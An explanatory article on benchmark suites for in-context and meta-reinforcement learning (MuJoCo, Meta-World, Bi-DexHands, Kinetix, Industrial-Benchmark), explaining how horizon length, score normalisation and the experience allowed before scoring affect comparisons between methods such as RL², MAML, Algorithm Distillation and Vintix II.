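# Benchmark suites for in-context and meta-reinforcement learning: how the design of the tasks changes what comparisons show

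## What does it mean to adapt to an unseen task, and how is it measured?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The method works, but slowly. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of rounds per game, or close to 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to make agents learn new tasks faster by first training them on many others. In-context reinforcement learning also keeps the weights of the agent's neural network fixed after training, so the agent can learn about a new task only from the record in its input of what it has just seen and done.

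Researchers compare such agents on suites of simulated control tasks, including MuJoCo, Meta-World, Bi-DexHands, Kinetix and the Industrial-Benchmark. The scores are hard to interpret because an agent can do well on an unfamiliar task without learning anything about it. Vintix (2025) and its successor both illustrate this problem. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained the successor on 209 tasks from ten domains and tested it on 46 others.

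### Tasks, episodes, trials and context

Formally, a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon, which is the maximum number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to the end, and the sum of its rewards is the return. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

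*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses a toy problem called Dark Room. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps. It knows its own coordinates but cannot see the goal square, and it receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches that square. Each possible goal square defines a separate task, so the tasks share the same states, actions and rules of movement and differ only in their reward function.

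A family of tasks like this, together with the probability of drawing each one, is a task distribution. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that it could contain any tasks, but that in practice the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in reward, dynamics or starting states. The test tasks may come from a different distribution than the training tasks. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines a task as out-of-distribution if it can appear at test time but had zero probability in training. This definition doesn't measure how far a task is from the training tasks, so it covers both a Dark Room goal one square away from a training goal and an entirely different robot.

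Duan and colleagues defined a trial as a series of episodes on the same task, across which the agent keeps its memory. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state. When the trial ends, the agent loses its memory and faces a newly drawn task. The agent trains to maximise reward over the whole trial. In Dark Room, where one episode is barely enough to find the goal, it can still score well by searching for the first episode or two and then walking straight to the goal in the rest. Some evaluations also leave the first few episodes out of the score, which reduces the penalty for risky exploration.

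The context is the part of this history that the model can read when it chooses an action. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as

C_t = ((s₀, a₀, r₀), …, (s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})), with C₀ empty,

where s, a and r stand for state, action and reward. The policy is then π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t): the probability of an action given the current state and the context. The weights θ stay fixed and C grows with every step, so any adaptation has to happen through C. Real models have a limited window. Vintix II reads sequences of 4,096 tokens, at one token per step, which is about 40 episodes of Meta-World, and drops the oldest step when the window is full.

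### Being told the task and having to find out

A multi-task agent also handles many tasks with one network, but it gets a label, a goal position or an instruction that identifies the current task, so it needs only the skill to perform it. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designers withhold that information at test time, though they may still use it in training. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, describes algorithms that rely on a unique label for each training task but do not need one in testing. Beck and colleagues treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state. The agent sees the ordinary state, its previous action and the previous reward, and must infer the task from these over time. The best action therefore depends on the whole history, not just on what the agent currently observes.

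In-context reinforcement learning is the part of this field in which the model's weights stay frozen. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also requires that the context contain evidence the model can use to change its later decisions in a way that suits the task, so having a prompt is not enough. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "in-context improvement" for the observable effect, which is that performance rises as task-related information accumulates.

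### How the compared methods learn

RL² uses a recurrent network, which has an internal memory that changes at every step. Its input includes the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trials, while the memory adapts within a single trial. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected an average reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method with an optimality proof. The same network caught up when it was trained to imitate the Gittins choices, so the gap came from the reinforcement learning used to train the weights rather than from the network itself.

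*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presents MAML, a method for learning good starting weights θ. On each training task, the agent runs a few episodes and takes one gradient step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the negative of the expected return and α is the step size. It then collects new episodes with the adapted weights θ′, and an outer loop uses them to update θ so that performance after the step improves. At test time, the agent runs episodes on the new task and takes one or a few gradient steps from θ. MAML is meta-reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count as in-context learning because the weights change at test time.

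Algorithm Distillation trains a model to imitate the process of learning. Laskin and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete learning history. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding history. Because behaviour improves along each history, the model can predict accurately only by outputting a slightly better policy than the one in its context. The context had to span two to four episodes for this to work nearly optimally. A control model trained only on expert episodes failed to learn in context in most of their environments, which suggests that the record of improvement matters, not just the good examples. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that the method requires thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn from context can fade as training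 continues. Vintix scaled the method up to several domains, replacing real learning histories with data from demonstrators under progressively varying amounts of noise.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which does not need learning histories for training. The model receives a state and a sample of experience from some task, possibly quite poor experience, and is trained to predict the best action in that state. When it has little evidence, its predictions spread over many actions, and sampling from them makes it explore without having been explicitly trained to do so. On unseen goals in a larger Dark Room, the model achieved a return of 61.5 when given random experience with an average return of 1.1. Under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to posterior sampling, which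 picks one task from those that are plausible given the evidence and acts optimally for it. Vintix II builds on this method and adds an output stage for continuous actions such as joint torques.

A last group learns from demonstrations and does not try to improve by trial and error. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents JAT, which copies expert behaviour across very different domains and was tested on the tasks it had trained on. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent of the same name that takes on new tasks using a library of demonstrations of the test task. At every step, the agent retrieves the 19 recorded states nearest to the current one, feeds them to a transformer, and blends the transformer's output with the action from the closest match. Sridhar and colleagues also tried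 using the closest match alone, with no neural network policy and no training, and this equalled or beat the leading generalist agents in their tests. When they removed the blending, REGENT did no better than a random agent on unseen tasks.

### Cold start and prompted evaluation

That copier is a good reason to ask what the context contained when the test began. In a cold start, the context is empty and the agent has to gather its own experience. In prompted evaluation, the experimenters fill the context beforehand with demonstrations of the test task. Lee et al. and Polubarov et al. call these settings "online" and "offline", which can be confusing because those words also describe whether an agent interacts with its environment during *training*.

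A cold start tests exploration, whereas a prompted test mainly tests whether the model reads the demonstrations correctly. In the Vintix II version, the prompt stays fixed, so the model never sees the results of its own actions in that context and cannot learn from them. But a prompt need not prevent learning. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with behaviour ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, then let the agent add its own steps. Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was close to optimal, while their expert-only control stayed roughly at the level of the behaviour it was given.

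In eight of the ten domains covered by its 46 unseen tasks, Vintix II does about as well from a cold start as it does with demonstrations in its prompt. In the other two, Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, it does worse from a cold start. The similar scores in the eight domains could mean that the agent explored successfully, or equally that it never needed the information in the demonstrations.

### The normalised score

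Raw returns do not compare across tasks, since one task may pay out in thousands and another in fractions. The papers on REGENT and Vintix II therefore rescale them:

normalised score = (score − random) / (demonstrator − random)

Here "random" is the return of a policy that acts at random, and "demonstrator" is the return of the trained policy or controller that supplied the data. Suppose a random policy earns 200 on some task, the demonstrator earns 3,200, and the model earns 2,450. The normalised score is (2,450 − 200) / (3,200 − 200) = 0.75. Without the subtraction, the model would score 77% and the random policy would score 6% instead of 0. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Vintix II scores 1.02 on the unseen tasks of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, so it slightly beat the demonstrator, though it did not necessarily drive perfectly. To combine tasks, papers often use the interquartile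 mean, the average of the middle half of the scores.

A single score for a whole trial also doesn't show how the agent's score changed from episode to episode. An agent that scores 0.5 in its first episode and 1.0 in its last can average 0.75 over the trial, the same as an agent that scores 0.75 in every episode.

### What a high score can mean

A high score on an unseen task has three main explanations: the agent learned during the test, it recognised a task from training, or it followed a fixed policy that happens to work on every variant.

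The usual evidence that an agent learns during the test is that its performance rises with the length of the context while its weights stay frozen. An agent that merely works out which familiar task it is facing will show the same rise, because recognition also takes evidence. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised training tasks cannot explain the rise, because the test tasks can differ drastically from them, and that the only plausible explanation is a learning process inside the network. This argument depends on the test tasks really being different from the training tasks.

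An agent may succeed at a test task by recognizing its similarity to training tasks. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early in-context agents identified the training tasks most similar to the test task and acted as if they were in one of them. The theory behind the Decision-Pretrained Transformer is similar, since posterior sampling draws its guesses from the training distribution, and the performance guarantee of Lee and colleagues covers only test tasks that had some probability in training. To separate learning from recognition, the test needs tasks on which the answers that worked in training are wrong. Laskin and colleagues used a ten-armed bandit in which the good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. RL² coped with the familiar version but failed on the reversed one, while Algorithm Distillation did nearly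 as well as the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated. This is strong evidence of learning, but not conclusive, because the even-numbered arms were occasionally the good ones in training too.

Duan and colleagues noted that training forces an agent to adapt only if different tasks require different strategies. If one walking gait works at every gravity setting in a test, the agent's score can start high and stay high without any adaptation. On its training tasks in Kinetix, MuJoCo and two other domains, Vintix II comes close to the demonstrator in the first episode. Polubarov and colleagues take this as a sign of strong prior knowledge that needs only a few episodes of correction, but a fixed policy, which ignores its context, would produce the same curve. Running the model with a permanently empty context would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a fixed policy would score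 just as well.

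## What do the main suites contain?

The five main suites differ in what changes between variants of a task and in whether the agent can observe the change. Whether a fixed policy can do well on every variant depends on both of these properties. Most of the suites' designers did not have in-context learning in mind, and only Meta-World and Bi-DexHands included tests for meta-reinforcement learning.

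### MuJoCo

MuJoCo is a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa introduced in 2012. It calculates how a body made of rigid parts moves when motors turn its joints and when the parts touch the ground or each other. In reinforcement learning papers the name often refers instead to 11 control tasks that run on this engine and come with Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of test environments.

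Six of the tasks require moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two and Ant has four. HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid are roughly what their names suggest. In HumanoidStandup, the humanoid has to get up from the floor. InvertedPendulum and InvertedDoublePendulum involve balancing one and two poles, respectively, on a moving cart. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and in Pusher, it has to push an object to one.

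The agent observes positions, angles and velocities, and in most of the tasks its actions are torques at the joints. The formats vary widely. InvertedPendulum has 4 observation numbers and 1 action number, HalfCheetah has 17 and 6, and Humanoid has 17 action numbers and about 350 observation numbers or slightly more, depending on the version. In the locomotion tasks the reward is mostly speed minus effort. For HalfCheetah it is

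r = v − 0.1 Σ aᵢ²,

where v is the forward speed and the aᵢ are the six action numbers. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also receive a bonus for every step on which they have not fallen over.

Each of these is a single task, or close to it. The starting state differs slightly from episode to episode, and in the two arm tasks the target or the object moves, but the agent can see where it is, so there is nothing hidden to adapt to. Researchers who want a task distribution have to make one, for example by changing gravity or by rewarding a different running direction, as Finn and colleagues did when they tested MAML. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) argues that such distributions are too narrow, because an agent that has only practised running in different directions is unlikely to learn quickly how to open a door.

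### Meta-World

Yu and colleagues built 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot, a Sawyer arm at a table, using the MuJoCo physics engine. The arm opens doors and drawers, presses buttons, hammers in a nail, inserts a peg, and pushes a mug under a coffee machine. All the tasks combine reaching, pushing and grasping, so a skill learned on one can help with another. To check that each task was learnable, they trained a separate agent on each. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned all 50 tasks at least to some degree.

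The positions of objects and goals also vary within each task. Strictly, each combination of reward function, starting position and target position is a separate task, so Meta-World's "50 tasks" are 50 families of tasks. Yu and colleagues varied the positions partly because, if they were fixed, a model could memorise that an object in one place is always a door and an object in another is always a drawer. Varying them makes this shortcut much less useful. It also makes different families overlap, since closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost the same from some starting positions.

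Each action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper through space, and the fourth opens or closes it. The agent doesn't have to work out how to turn each joint of the arm, which makes control much simpler than in most of the MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

The observation always has 39 numbers, whatever the task. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, an updated release of the suite, describe its layout:

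| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Location of the gripper (x, y, z) |
| 3 | How far the gripper is open |
| 4–6 | Location of the first object |
| 7–10 | Orientation of the first object, as four numbers (a quaternion) |
| 11–13 | Location of the second object |
| 14–17 | Orientation of the second object |
| 18–35 | The same 18 numbers from the previous step |
| 36–38 | Location of the goal |

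If a task has only one object, the fields for the second contain zeros. The agent can use the numbers from the previous step to tell how fast things are moving. The last three fields matter most for adaptation. In Meta-World's multi-task tests, they contain the goal, and the agent also receives a task label. In the meta-reinforcement learning tests, they contain zeros, and the agent gets no label.

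The reward on each step lies between 0 and 10, and 10 means that the task is solved. (An older set of reward functions uses a different scale.) The reaching task has the simplest formula. The agent gets 10 whenever the gripper is within 5 cm of the goal, and the reward falls smoothly with distance, to a little over 1 at the gripper's starting point. When the goal fields are empty, the agent can therefore use the reward to tell whether the gripper is getting closer, and in principle it could locate the goal after a few moves in different directions. Harder tasks add terms for grasping and placing.

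Success is a yes-or-no measure, separate from the reward, and usually means that the object is within a few centimetres of its goal. Yu and colleagues scored agents by success rate because the size of the reward does not directly show whether a policy has completed the task.

They defined three adaptation tests:

- **ML1** uses a single family, such as reaching, pushing, or picking up and placing. The agent trains on 50 random combinations of object and goal positions and is tested on 50 new ones.
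- **ML10** has ten training families and five different test families.
- **ML45** has 45 training families and five test families.

ML1 tests parametric variation, much like changing the direction in which a MuJoCo robot must run. In ML10 and ML45, the agent must handle new kinds of objects and movements, although Yu and colleagues chose the training tasks to resemble the test tasks in structure. The episodes in their study lasted 500 steps, longer than in some later work.

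On ML10, the tested version of RL² reached a success rate of 86.9% on the training tasks but only 35.8% on the test tasks, while MAML reached 44.4% and 31.6%. On the ML45 test tasks, MAML did better, with 39.9% against 33.3% for RL². Both gaps on the test tasks are small, because each test set has only five tasks and completely solving one more would add 20 percentage points. RL²'s drop from 86.9% to 35.8% on ML10 is much harder to explain by the choice of a single task.

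### Bi-DexHands

Bi-DexHands follows the structure of Meta-World's tests but uses a robot that is much harder to control. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 tasks for two simulated Shadow Hands, robot hands about the size and shape of a man's. The suite runs on Isaac Gym, which can simulate thousands of copies of a task in parallel on one graphics card.

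The designers matched the tasks to the ages at which children learn similar skills. Pushing a block corresponds to 5 or 6 months, opening a door to 13 months, and catching a thrown object to 4 years. Only some adults can do another of the tasks, throwing two objects from hand to hand at the same time. The objects come from two public collections of everyday items, and their starting and target positions change at random between episodes.

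Each hand has 24 joints, and the policy controls 20 of them. In the Hand Over task the hands stay in place, so the action has 40 numbers. In most other tasks the policy can also move and rotate each hand, which adds six numbers per hand, for a total of 52.

The observation is about ten times as long as Meta-World's. In Catch Underarm, where one hand throws an object to the other, it has 422 numbers. Each hand accounts for 199 of them:

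- 72 for the positions, velocities and forces of the joints
- 65 for the positions, orientations and velocities of the fingertips
- 30 for the forces and torques on the fingertips
- 6 for the position and rotation of the hand's base
- 26 for the hand's previous action

The remaining 24 numbers give the object's position, orientation and velocity, the target position and orientation, and how far the object still has to rotate. Other tasks have slightly different totals. Hand Over has 398 because the bases do not move, the door tasks have 428 because they include the positions of two handles, and the task of throwing two objects has 446. The suite is still in use. *R^2E* (2026), a paper on designing reward functions automatically, gives the same 422 and 52 for the Catch Abreast task.

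For throwing and catching, the reward depends only on how close the object is to its target:

r = exp[−0.2(α d_t + d_r)],

where d_t is the distance to the target, d_r is the difference in rotation, and α sets the balance between them. The reward is 1 when the object is exactly in place and shrinks towards 0 as it moves away. Where the hands must hold something, the reward usually adds up three distances. To open a door outward, for example, it is

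r = 0.2 − d_left − d_right + 2d,

where d_left and d_right are the distances from each hand to its handle and d is the distance between the two handles, which grows as the doors open. For closing the doors inward, the last term becomes 2(1 − d), so the agent gains by doing the opposite. A new agent would not need the reward to tell these two tasks apart, however, because the doors start closed in one and open in the other.

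The hardest adaptation test is ML20, in which the agent trains on 15 tasks and is tested on the other five. As in Meta-World, the agent receives no task label. The smaller tests are ML1, which varies the hidden goal within one task, and ML4, which has three training tasks and one test task, all involving catching.

Chen and colleagues found that PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well on most of the tasks when they trained a separate policy for each. The picture changed completely when one agent had to handle them all. They tested ProMP, a meta-learning method related to MAML, on ML20 and reported these average rewards:

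| | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −2.9 | 0.27 |
| ProMP | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| PPO trained on each task alone | 33.7 | 26.1 |

With single-task PPO as the demonstrator, ProMP's normalised score is about 0.08 on the training tasks and 0.003 on the test tasks. These figures are rough because they come from averages of raw rewards, which give more weight to tasks with larger rewards. Still, ProMP learned so little from the training tasks that its test result is almost no evidence of how well it generalises. Even multi-task PPO, which was given task labels and trained on all 20 tasks, averaged only 8.9, compared with 32.5 for a separate policy for each task.

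A newer suite, *BiDex-100* (2026), has more than 100 two-handed tasks. It pairs familiar and unfamiliar variants of its tasks and fixes the random seeds for evaluation, so that results from different papers are easier to compare.

### Kinetix

Meta-World and Bi-DexHands offer a few dozen tasks made by hand. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate a practically unlimited supply of two-dimensional physics puzzles, called levels. Every level consists of circles, polygons, thrusters and joints, and some joints have motors. These parts are enough to make a car, a walking robot, a pinball table or a simple version of several MuJoCo tasks.

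The rules are the same everywhere. The agent has to make the green shape touch the blue one, which ends the episode with a reward of +1. If the green shape touches a red one, the episode ends with −1. Because an agent might rarely reach the goal by chance, there is also a small reward for getting closer:

r = κ(d_t − d_{t+1}),

where d_t is the distance between the green and blue shapes at step t, and κ is a constant small enough to keep this term from dominating.

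Levels come in three sizes, with room for different numbers of parts:

| Size | Circles | Polygons | Thrusters | Joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Four of the polygons are always the floor, the ceiling and the two walls, so a small level has room for only one other polygon.

The agent controls all the motors and thrusters at once. In the simpler of the two action formats, each motor runs forwards, runs backwards or stays off, and each thruster is on or off. In the continuous format, the agent also chooses how much power to use. The standard observation lists every part with its physical properties, including position, velocity, mass and friction. Other versions join these values into a single vector or show the level as an image.

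Each shape's entry also contains its role, which corresponds to its colour. The agent can therefore see what it has to bring together, what it has to avoid and how every part is connected. Matthews and colleagues point out that a single policy without memory could in theory play every level perfectly. Because a perfect agent could ignore its history, the original Kinetix is a poor test of in-context learning, however varied its levels are. Removing the colours greatly changes what the suite tests.

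Random generation produces many useless levels. The generator makes sure that each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and it throws out levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing. It cannot tell which of the rest are impossible. During training, Matthews and colleagues therefore had the agent try a large number of levels at regular intervals and selected those with a high value of

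p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Impossible levels drop out automatically, and so do levels that the agent has mastered.

The agents trained for 5 billion steps and then attempted levels from a hand-designed set of 74. They solved most of the small levels without practising on them, but fewer of the medium ones, and on the large ones they improved only slowly. In one level, a car has to back away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump. The general agent managed this about 5% of the time, whereas an agent that trained only on that level for a billion steps never did. The general agent had this kind of advantage on only two of the 74 levels.

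The agents never trained on the handmade levels, but the random generator could in principle have produced any of them, so the levels are not strictly out-of-distribution. They are still a serious test of generalisation, because the chance of randomly generating a working walker or pinball table is tiny. They test whether one fixed policy works in new situations, not whether an agent can learn during the test.

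### The Industrial-Benchmark

Everything relevant is visible in Kinetix, whereas much of the Industrial-Benchmark's state is hidden and actions can take several steps to show their full effect. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Siemens, describe the benchmark in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017). They designed it to be about as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine, without modelling any particular machine.

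The agent adjusts three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each of which runs from 0 to 100. Its action consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 that raise or lower these settings. One step can change velocity by at most 1, gain by 10 and shift by about 5.75. The agent observes six numbers:

- the current velocity, gain and shift
- the setpoint p, an outside condition such as the demand on a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine
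- consumption c, which stands for the resources used
- fatigue f, which stands for wear

The reward is r = −c − 3f, so the agent should keep both consumption and fatigue low. The difficulty is that lowering one tends to raise the other. Consumption depends largely on an operational cost,

θ = exp[(2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100],

where v is velocity and g is gain. Higher velocity and gain raise this cost but reduce fatigue. With p and g both at 50, for example, the formulas give these values before noise and other adjustments:

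| Velocity | Operational cost | Basic fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 275 |
| 50 | 70 | 61 |
| 100 | 518 | 25 |

A velocity somewhere in the middle is clearly better than either extreme, but the agent cannot find it by changing the setting and looking at the next reward. The cost that enters consumption is a weighted average of the operational costs from five to nine steps earlier:

(θ_{t−5} + 2θ_{t−6} + 3θ_{t−7} + 2θ_{t−8} + θ_{t−9}) / 9.

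When the agent changes velocity, the resulting change in operational cost affects consumption only after several steps, and then gradually. Fatigue responds sooner, but it contains random jumps. Bad settings can also push a hidden variable past a threshold, after which it grows by 10% per step and keeps fatigue high. The best policy keeps moving the third setting, shift, up and down in a slow wave around a point that depends on p, so no constant combination of settings is optimal.

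A full description of the Industrial-Benchmark's state needs at least 20 numbers, of which the agent sees six. The other 14 are the last nine operational costs and five hidden variables. Hein and colleagues allow the agent to estimate these from its past observations and actions. A model with a longer context can therefore do better by estimating the machine's current state more accurately, even if it learns nothing about which task it faces. This makes a rising score harder to interpret than in Meta-World, where the hidden goal is the main thing to discover.

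The setpoint, p, turns the benchmark into a family of tasks. The agent cannot change p, but p affects the costs, the wear, the noise and the best position for shift. Raising p by 50 while leaving the other settings alone multiplies the operational cost by e, or about 2.7. Researchers can hold p constant, so that each value defines a different task, and the tasks become less alike as the values move apart. They can also let p drift within an episode, at a rate that changes after a random period of 1 to 100 steps. In both cases the agent observes p, so if it has trained on enough values it can tell which version of the task it has, much like a multi-task agent with a label, although it still has to deal with the delays and hidden variables.

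Hein and colleagues published the design without scores for any learning method. Largely the same team had already used it in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017), where they searched for good control policies using only recorded data. The data came from random control, with 1,000 steps at each of ten setpoints. Learning from recordings reflects a common situation in industry, where free exploration could damage the equipment, but it does not test quick adaptation to a new setpoint. The design paper suggests a transfer experiment that comes closer to testing this, in which a learner has a lot of data from p = 50 and only a little from p = 75.

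Papers use the benchmark in different ways. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the setpoint is a target, and the agent has to bring the velocity to it, for example from 50 to 70, while keeping costs down. The original reward has no such target, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### The other suites in Vintix II

Vintix II also includes five other suites, most of them closer to engineering applications. *Controlgym* (2023) presents 36 linear control problems based on systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and power grids, along with others based on partial differential equations. The linear problems involve different systems, but in all of them the agent has to bring the state to zero without too much control effort. In CityLearn the agent manages energy storage in groups of buildings, and in Sinergym it controls heating and cooling in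 buildings. MetaDrive generates roads for a simulated car, and HumEnv has a simulated human body perform a wide range of movements and poses.

### The five main suites compared

The table describes each main suite in its original form. The last column shows how much of the variation the agent has to discover for itself.

| Suite | Tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | What varies, and whether the agent sees it |
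|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 11 tasks: locomotion, standing up, balancing and arm control | 4 to about 350 numbers or slightly more | 1 to 17 numbers | Mostly speed minus effort; balance or distance to a target in some tasks | Very little: starting states, and visible target or object positions in the arm tasks |
| Meta-World | 50 families for one robot arm | 39 numbers | 4 numbers | 0 to 10 per step, with 10 for a solved task | Objects and goals; object positions are visible, but the goal and task label are hidden in ML1, ML10 and ML45 |
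| Bi-DexHands | 20 tasks for two robot hands | 398 to 446 numbers in the tasks described above | 40 or 52 numbers | Based on distances between hands, objects and targets | Objects and their start and target positions; normally visible, but ML1 hides the goal and ML20 gives no task label |
| Kinetix | Unlimited random levels and 74 handmade ones | A list of all parts and their properties | One control for each motor or thruster | +1 for green touching blue, −1 for green touching red, plus a small term for getting closer | The whole layout; fully visible, including colours |
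| Industrial-Benchmark | One simulated plant with a setpoint from 0 to 100 | 6 numbers, out of at least 20 that describe the state | 3 numbers | −c − 3f | The setpoint; visible, although much of the plant's state is hidden |

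## How do episode length and the experience allowed before scoring change a comparison?

In Meta-World, the agent keeps collecting reward after the arm finishes its task, until the episode reaches its horizon, which varies widely between studies. The original study and the work on AMAGO-2 (2024), a transformer-based descendant of RL², used 500 steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) used 200, and JAT, Vintix and Vintix II used 100.

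The papers also differ in how much experience an agent gets before scoring starts, and in whether that experience is its own or a demonstrator's. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the differences the papers report between methods.

### Why the Vintix papers use 100 steps

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) say in *Vintix* that they chose the short horizon to keep the dataset small and to fit more episodes into the model's context. Their Meta-World data contain about 670,000 episodes, or 67 million steps. At 500 steps each, those episodes would total 335 million steps, more than the 223 million in their whole four-domain dataset.

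The second saving follows from simple division, since Vintix, like Vintix II, uses one token per step. Counting only complete episodes:

| Horizon | Episodes in Vintix II's context (4,096 steps) | Episodes in Vintix's context (8,192 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 40 | 81 |
| 200 steps | 20 | 40 |
| 500 steps | 8 | 16 |

The token format also affects how many episodes fit in the context. Vintix combines the previous action, the previous reward and the current observation into a single token. Algorithm Distillation originally gave each its own token, and in that format 8,192 tokens would hold only 27 episodes of 100 steps.

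Vintix probably gains more from the extra episodes than Vintix II does. It learns from ordered histories in which the demonstrator's noise gradually fades. Each Meta-World history runs for 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes, so a window of 81 episodes covers about 8% of the way from random to expert behaviour. With 500-step episodes, the window would cover under 2%, and the improvement inside it would be much harder to detect. Vintix II trains on contexts whose steps are in random order and has no position markers, so it gets no direct sign of where episodes begin and end or which came later. A short horizon mostly gives it a better mix of steps, because if the arm finishes at step 50 of a 500-step episode, the remaining nine-tenths shows a task that is already done.

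The need to fit several episodes into the context also affected other suites in Vintix II. CityLearn's two original tasks each cover a year of building data, which is more than twice as long as the context. Polubarov and colleagues split them into months of 729 steps, so five episodes fit. They also limited Industrial-Benchmark episodes to 250 steps, so 16 fit. HalfCheetah episodes in MuJoCo still have 1,000 steps, and only four fit. The figure of "40 episodes of context" therefore applies to Meta-World, not to the model in general.

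The first Vintix paper says that 100 steps are "often" enough to complete the tasks, while the second says that they are enough for every task in the benchmark. The demonstrators' returns suggest that some tasks leave little time to spare. Each solved step gives a reward of 10, so a return of 261 on the shelf-placing task means that the demonstrator received full reward on at most 26 of its 100 steps, on average. On the drawer-closing task its return was 866, which allows up to 86 such steps. An agent slightly slower than the demonstrator loses far more of the available reward on the shelf task than on the drawer task.

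### What the horizon does to the score

Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step before it succeeds and 10 per step afterwards. If it succeeds after s steps and the horizon is H, its return is

s + 10(H − s).

Compare a fast agent that succeeds at step 20 with a slow one that succeeds at step 80:

| Horizon | Fast agent's return | Slow agent's return | Slow as a share of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 820 | 280 | 34% |
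| 200 | 1,820 | 1,280 | 70% |
| 500 | 4,820 | 4,280 | 89% |

The slow agent is 540 points behind in every row. Only the reward that both agents collect after finishing changes, and at 500 steps it is so large that the 540-point gap looks small.

Normalising the scores widens the gap between the agents further. If a random policy never succeeds and the fast agent is the demonstrator, the slow agent's normalised score is (H − 80) / (H − 20), which is 0.25 at a horizon of 100 and 0.88 at a horizon of 500. Success rate, which Meta-World uses, would be 100% for both agents at either horizon. But success rate can still depend on the horizon, since an agent that needs 150 steps always fails when the horizon is 100 and always succeeds when it is 500.

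Both horizons are valid, but a return over 100 steps mostly measures how quickly the agent finishes, while a return over 500 steps mostly measures whether it finishes at all. The difference matters for agents that must find a hidden goal, because searching takes time. In the example, 60 steps of searching would reduce the normalised score by three-quarters at the short horizon and by an eighth at the long one. A test with short episodes therefore penalises exploration more heavily in the episode where it happens, but it gives the agent more episodes in which to use what it found.

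Polubarov and colleagues warn in the first Vintix paper that two differences complicate direct comparison with AMAGO-2. Their episodes are shorter, at 500 steps, and AMAGO-2's results are total returns over three consecutive episodes.

### How much experience comes before the score

In Meta-World+, McLean and colleagues give MAML and RL² ten episodes to adapt before measuring success, so early exploration doesn't count toward the score, unlike in AMAGO-2's evaluation.

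| Paper | Experience allowed | What counts towards the result |
|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues, Meta-World+ | 10 adaptation episodes | Success rate in 3 further episodes for each goal position |
| AMAGO-2, as the first Vintix paper describes it | 3 consecutive episodes | Total return over all three |
| Schmied and colleagues | 40 episodes in Dark Room, 30 in a maze game | Reward in each episode, with improvement as the main criterion |
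| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix | The number of episodes that works best for each task | Average over 100 episodes from that point |
| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix II, cold start | The agent's own episodes, from an empty context | Normalised return |
| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix II, prompted | 2,500 steps of demonstrations | Normalised return |

(Schmied and colleagues call a single episode a "trial".)

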